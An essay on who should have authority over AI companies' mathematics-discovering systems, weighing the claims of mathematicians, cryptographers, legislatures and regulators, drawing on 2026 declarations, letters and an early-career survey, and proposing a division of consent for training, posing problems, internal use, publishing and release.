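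Different decisions call for different expertise. AI researchers know the most about training and internal use. Mathematicians can judge which problems are worth posing and whether a proof is fit to publish, while cryptographers can tell whether the proof endangers a cipher. But an expert who can estimate the chance of harm has no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept. Expertise is therefore a better reason to make a company consult someone than to let that person decide.

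Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This principle supports giving young mathematicians a say in which problems a company chooses, and everyone who relies on encryption a say in whether it publishes an attack. If a model could speed up AI research, the principle supports giving almost everybody a say, from training through to release. It is hard to apply because nobody knows whom an undiscovered theorem will affect.

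An elected legislature has a recognised right to bind people who disagree with it. In principle it has the authority to make all five decisions, but it is better suited to setting general rules on training, internal use and release than to judging particular problems or proofs, which few legislators could do. It also answers only to its own voters, but a broken cipher would harm people in every country.

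### The mathematicians' case

Mathematicians set out a joint position on 2 June 2026 in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. It began at a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University the previous September, and a smaller group then spent eight months drafting the text. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

The drafters think mathematicians want a proof to show why a result is true, and want particular people to take credit for it and answer for its errors. They think mathematicians also believe that, in principle, nobody should need a company's private knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. The drafters fear that companies will favour questions that suit machines over those that experts consider important. They write that mathematicians have a recognised position in universities and public policy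 but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions.

But they do not ask for such a role. They want companies to follow mathematicians' usual standards in joint work and let employees speak openly about company policy. They ask governments to regulate the industry and fund public computing as an alternative to it. They also advise mathematicians to choose their tools carefully and withdraw from harmful work. Withdrawing puts less pressure on companies as their systems need less human help.

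The declaration also begins to make a different claim. Companies trained their models on published mathematics, and the models often fail to cite the work they draw on. This is a good argument for crediting mathematicians, and perhaps for paying them, but it doesn't by itself entitle them to control the models, any more than writing a textbook entitles someone to control what its readers do.

Twenty-five Fields medallists issued a sharper statement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted, they argue that solving problems has only ever been a proxy for understanding, which is hard to measure directly. A famous problem usually stays open because existing ideas are not enough to solve it, so for most of history anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians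 then studied and simplified that idea until students could learn it from a textbook. This made solved problems a fair measure of growing understanding.

An AI system can produce a correct proof that nobody understands. The number of solved problems then rises, but human understanding may not, so the count is no longer a reliable measure of understanding. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compared receiving such a proof to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

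The medallists think that mass-produced answers could do harm. Supervisors give students problems to develop their skills, and people must be willing to explain new ideas and connect them with older work. If companies use up the problems and people lose interest, there could be more theorems but fewer future mathematicians able to use them.

This argument gives a good reason to doubt a company's judgement of its own mathematics, because the company benefits from the proxy whether or not anyone learns from the proof. But it does not show who should judge instead. The medallists write that the outcome will largely depend on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", and they propose no way to share that control.

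Some of the medallists had viewed the companies favourably. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that Terence Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier. Tao acknowledged that the medallists, unlike the Leiden group, had not consulted other mathematicians, because they thought the matter too urgent.

### Replies to the medallists

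Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding to those who want to solve problems, with each group pursuing the other's goal as a means to its own. Gowers thinks the field has benefited from having both, and did not want to tell many colleagues that their temperament was wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.

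Gowers also gives evidence for the medallists' side. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He failed, but found a general pattern that he later understood much better than he would have from a lesson or a published proof.

His objection affects who should have authority. If mathematicians disagree about the purpose of their subject, no panel of them can justify blocking a problem on the ground that solving it would defeat that purpose. They agree much more widely that a paper should cite its sources and explain its argument, so they have a stronger claim to set standards for publication than to choose the problems.

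Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends proofs too long for one person to absorb. He compares the loss of problem-solving skill with the loss of older methods for finding longitude, which nobody mourns now that satellites provide it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because drivers can rely on engineers who understand satellite navigation, but there are some AI proofs that nobody understands.

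M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, thinks the medallists were naive to expect companies to share their aims. He agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for how many papers they publish. In his view, twenty-five of the most respected people in the field wasted a chance to demand changes to hiring and prizes. The criticism is fair, but universities' poor record of rewarding understanding does not make companies better judges of it.

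*Hindustan Times* asks whether the mathematicians are simply protecting their own position. They do have an interest to protect, which gives them a claim to be heard as people affected by the decision. That interest is also why they should not be the only judges when a result would help patients or engineers.

### Who bears the cost

Medallists and professors with permanent posts have less to lose than people still looking for one. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, conducted in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. 9% said it had risen, and about 76% expected permanent-track jobs to become harder to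 get, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, a Hindi report on the survey.

Some young mathematicians are also paying AI companies to keep up with a change they would rather avoid. Among respondents who reported how they pay for AI subscriptions, 62% use their own money for at least some of the cost. 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for OpenAI's most expensive plan. More than half of those who use AI for research do not enjoy it.

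Some of their comments describe harm that has already happened. One no longer dares to discuss unfinished work for fear that someone will give the problem to an AI. Another lost several weeks because a relevant AI-written paper was unclear and none of its human authors could explain it. Others report gains, such as faster literature searches and fewer days stuck on minor steps.

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Students who expect to leave may also still stay. On the other hand, almost everyone replied before OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. The survey can't establish how many people will leave, but it is good evidence that those with the least security expect to bear much of the harm.

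The responses also show that senior mathematicians do not necessarily speak for junior ones. One respondent was tired of tenured professors "pontificating" about understanding while doing nothing for the next generation. Another suspected that the people who expect mathematicians to earn a living by explaining AI proofs already have permanent jobs, and doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale. A council of eminent professors, like the group that advises OpenAI, can therefore claim expertise but has a weak claim to represent those most affected. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers could elect some of its members.

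A few respondents thought the whole discussion was too narrow, because they worried more about whether people would survive advanced AI than about whether mathematics would remain a rewarding career. They thought a council of mathematicians of any age would be the wrong body to decide whether to train stronger models.

### What mathematicians can decide for themselves

Mathematicians can change how they hire, publish and give credit without a company's consent. The October summit at Harvard concentrated on these changes. Harvard CMSA recommends rewarding explanation and giving credit for an independent proof or useful partial progress, even when an AI has produced overlapping work. This would protect a student whose thesis problem appeared in a batch of 722 manuscripts.

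Summit participants also suggested that departments might temporarily accept job applications that leave out future research plans, because an applicant who describes a promising problem now risks someone else solving it first with an AI. Under the report's recommendations, authors who do not specify their separate roles should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, regardless of what a computer has checked. A department could enforce that rule in its own hiring without waiting for journals to adopt it.

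Five organisers of the Leiden conference had proposed something more ambitious in March. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) want mathematicians to build open-source AI tools under the community's oversight, so that they depend less on any one company. They also want community-owned tests that include open-ended problems, so that companies compete on skills more useful to mathematicians, such as explaining a proof well. They propose a regularly updated, non-binding statement of ethics to guide dealings with AI developers, and they want students to help decide how their education changes.

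Commelin and colleagues see some bargaining power in the libraries of formal proofs that volunteers have written, and want licences that stop companies from exploiting these libraries without credit. But volunteers cannot take back code already released under an open licence, and companies can now write their own libraries. A university group could build its own useful proof-finding system, but would struggle to pay for a run on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project.

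Mathematicians disagree about whether to cooperate at all. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, urges them not to use AI and to oppose its development with their "intellectual authority". *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) instead recommends that they take ownership of the technology and use it for the mathematics they already care about. A united boycott would be the most direct way for mathematicians to impose a decision on a company, but this disagreement makes one unlikely.

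Even the powers mathematicians have depend on other people's money. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses the need to explain why society should keep a large pool of human experts once proving theorems is no longer their work. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) argues that discussion has focused too much on mathematicians' feelings and too little on their livelihoods and what they do for the public. It advises them to work with journalists, lawyers and policymakers. This is probably the better strategy, because a legislature has more reason to protect a service that voters need than a profession's enjoyment of its work.

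### A harmless proof that nobody understands

Anthropic's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is a good test of the mathematicians' claim. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) reports that it is roughly 250,000 pages long. The proof does not threaten any known system, and computers have already confirmed it. But according to 凤凰网, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time.

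If the company alone decides, it can announce the code and leave everyone else to make sense of it, which is more or less what happened. If mathematicians had a veto, they could insist on a readable account first, but that might take months or years. In the meantime nobody could safely use the theorem, although mathematicians had already proved many other results by assuming it was true. Some of them would be unhappy with the council for the delay. One survey respondent wrote of new mathematics, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

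Nobody should be able to suppress a harmless truth indefinitely because it was presented in an unhelpful form. Mathematicians can withhold journal approval, prizes and academic credit until somebody explains it. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft prepared for Dutch mathematicians, Brune and van Erven (2026) similarly want people to remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and vouching for its correctness, however much of the work an AI does.

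Refusing credit afterwards does not help a student whose problem an AI system has already solved. Following the advisory group's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented useful discoveries. A narrower rule could let a doctoral student reserve one problem for a year, during which participating companies would not pose it to their models. The companies could still choose from thousands of others. But a register of reserved problems would advertise good problems to anyone outside the scheme, and students might reserve famous problems they had no hope of solving. Supervisors could limit such reservations by confirming that the student had already begun work.

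### A result that threatens encryption

None of the claimants can safely decide alone whether to publish a practical attack on a cipher. The company bears only a small part of the possible damage. Most pure mathematicians do not know which banks or hospitals use the cipher, and the Leiden principle that anyone should be able to examine a proof would favour immediate publication. Billions of people are affected, and nobody can consult them without also telling attackers. An elected government can act for some of them in secret, but its intelligence agencies may want to use the attack.

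These claimants have different weaknesses, so they can partly correct one another. A small panel of cryptographers from several countries could decide when the company may publish the method, after hearing from the company and the government. The government could order a delay for a fixed period and renew it only by persuading the panel again. This would prevent an agency from keeping an attack for itself indefinitely and ensure that someone who understood the mathematics had agreed to keep it secret.

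The panel's claim to the final say rests mainly on knowledge, so it could not decide alone how much risk hospitals should bear while they replace a cipher. A legislature could settle that in advance with a general rule, such as one telling the panel to give priority to medical and payment systems. The panel would then work out which theorems affect those systems, so legislators would never need to see an attack.

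### A model that speeds up AI research

Mathematicians have little special claim to decide whether a company may use a model to build a stronger one, even if the model is mainly good at mathematics. Their subject does contribute to the danger. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* explains that a computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate endless problems and use the results to train a model. Companies hope that the skill will carry over to general reasoning. A decision to train a model on mathematics may therefore affect people outside mathematics.

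The company's researchers know most about how fast the models are improving. They also have the most to gain from continuing, and they would impose the risk on people who cannot avoid it by choosing another product. The case for requiring a democratic mandate is strongest here, and it applies from training to internal use because the harm could occur before release.

Mathematicians can still give evidence. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, asked it to treat the pace of AI development as an emergency. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* reports that almost 200 researchers eventually signed. The signatories reasoned that systems which had reached the level of top mathematicians were probably comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. That inference is uncertain,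 because computers can check proofs more easily than most practical work, which makes it easier to train systems for mathematics. But the signatories knew how quickly the systems had advanced in their own field. They asked the Society to warn the government and the media, and did not ask to make the decision themselves.

Besides such warnings, a public regulator would need to see the kind of internal data that Anthropic showed METR and then largely redacted from the published assessment. It would also have to accept that its own voters are only some of the people at risk. International agreements could give the others a say, but until they exist, a national regulator still answers to more of the people affected than a company's board does.

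### Dividing the authority

These cases point to different authorising bodies for different decisions. Drug trials already work roughly like this. A company normally needs the agreement of both an ethics committee and a national regulator before it can test a new drug on people, and it remains free to abandon the trial. A similar division for mathematics-discovering systems might look like this:

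| Decision | Whose consent the company would need | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Training a much stronger model | Public regulator | Democratic mandate |
| Posing a problem | Cryptography panel, if the problem is close to a cipher in use | Expert knowledge |
| Internal use | Public regulator, if the model will help to build its successor | Democratic mandate |
| Publishing a result | Cryptography panel, if the result could weaken a system in use | Expert knowledge |
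| Releasing a dangerous model | Public regulator | Democratic mandate |

In this arrangement, mathematicians would set the standards for credit and presentation but have no veto. Students could reserve problems. The company would need no outside consent for most of the 4,000 problems behind the October manuscripts. It could also refuse or stop deployment at any stage, which is the power that ownership best justifies.

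Requiring several approvals can delay a project. Suppose a project needs three, and each takes up to 14 days. If the bodies act one after another, the company may wait 42 days, nearly four times as long as OpenAI took from starting to train its model to announcing the Navier–Stokes proof. If they review the plans at the same time, the wait falls to 14 days, but this will not always be possible because nobody can review a theorem before it exists. Each additional veto also makes a good project more likely to be blocked, so legislators should add a body only where it covers a danger that the others would miss.

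When several bodies share the decision, each may also feel less responsible for it. Suppose three bodies each independently catch 80% of dangers. Together they miss fewer than 1%, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. But if each is less careful because it relies on the others, and catches only 40%, together they miss about 22%, which is more than the 20% a single careful body would miss. A company might become less careful too, and later tell the public that outsiders had approved everything.

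A single decision can also fall under more than one body's authority. OpenAI trained its model, posed problems to it and used it internally all at once, so under this scheme the regulator and the cryptography panel might each have thought the other was responsible for the run. Similarly, a faster way to multiply matrices is both a theorem the company can publish and a tool it can use for AI research. The simplest remedy is to require the consent of every body whose area a project touches. If the company is unsure which bodies those are, it should have to ask before it begins.

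The bodies will sometimes disagree about where their areas of authority end. A legislature can settle this by writing the boundaries into law, with courts to interpret them. Expertise cannot settle it because each body has its own experts, and counting the people affected cannot settle it when nobody knows who they are. The final say on these boundaries therefore belongs to the legislature, though it should never decide whether a theorem is true.

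The legislature should also make clear that outside consent does not excuse the company. Each body would answer for its decision on the question it was asked, and publish its reasons once that was safe. The cryptography panel, for instance, would answer for its judgement that a result did not weaken a cipher. The company would still answer for running the system, and for anything it knew but did not tell the panel.
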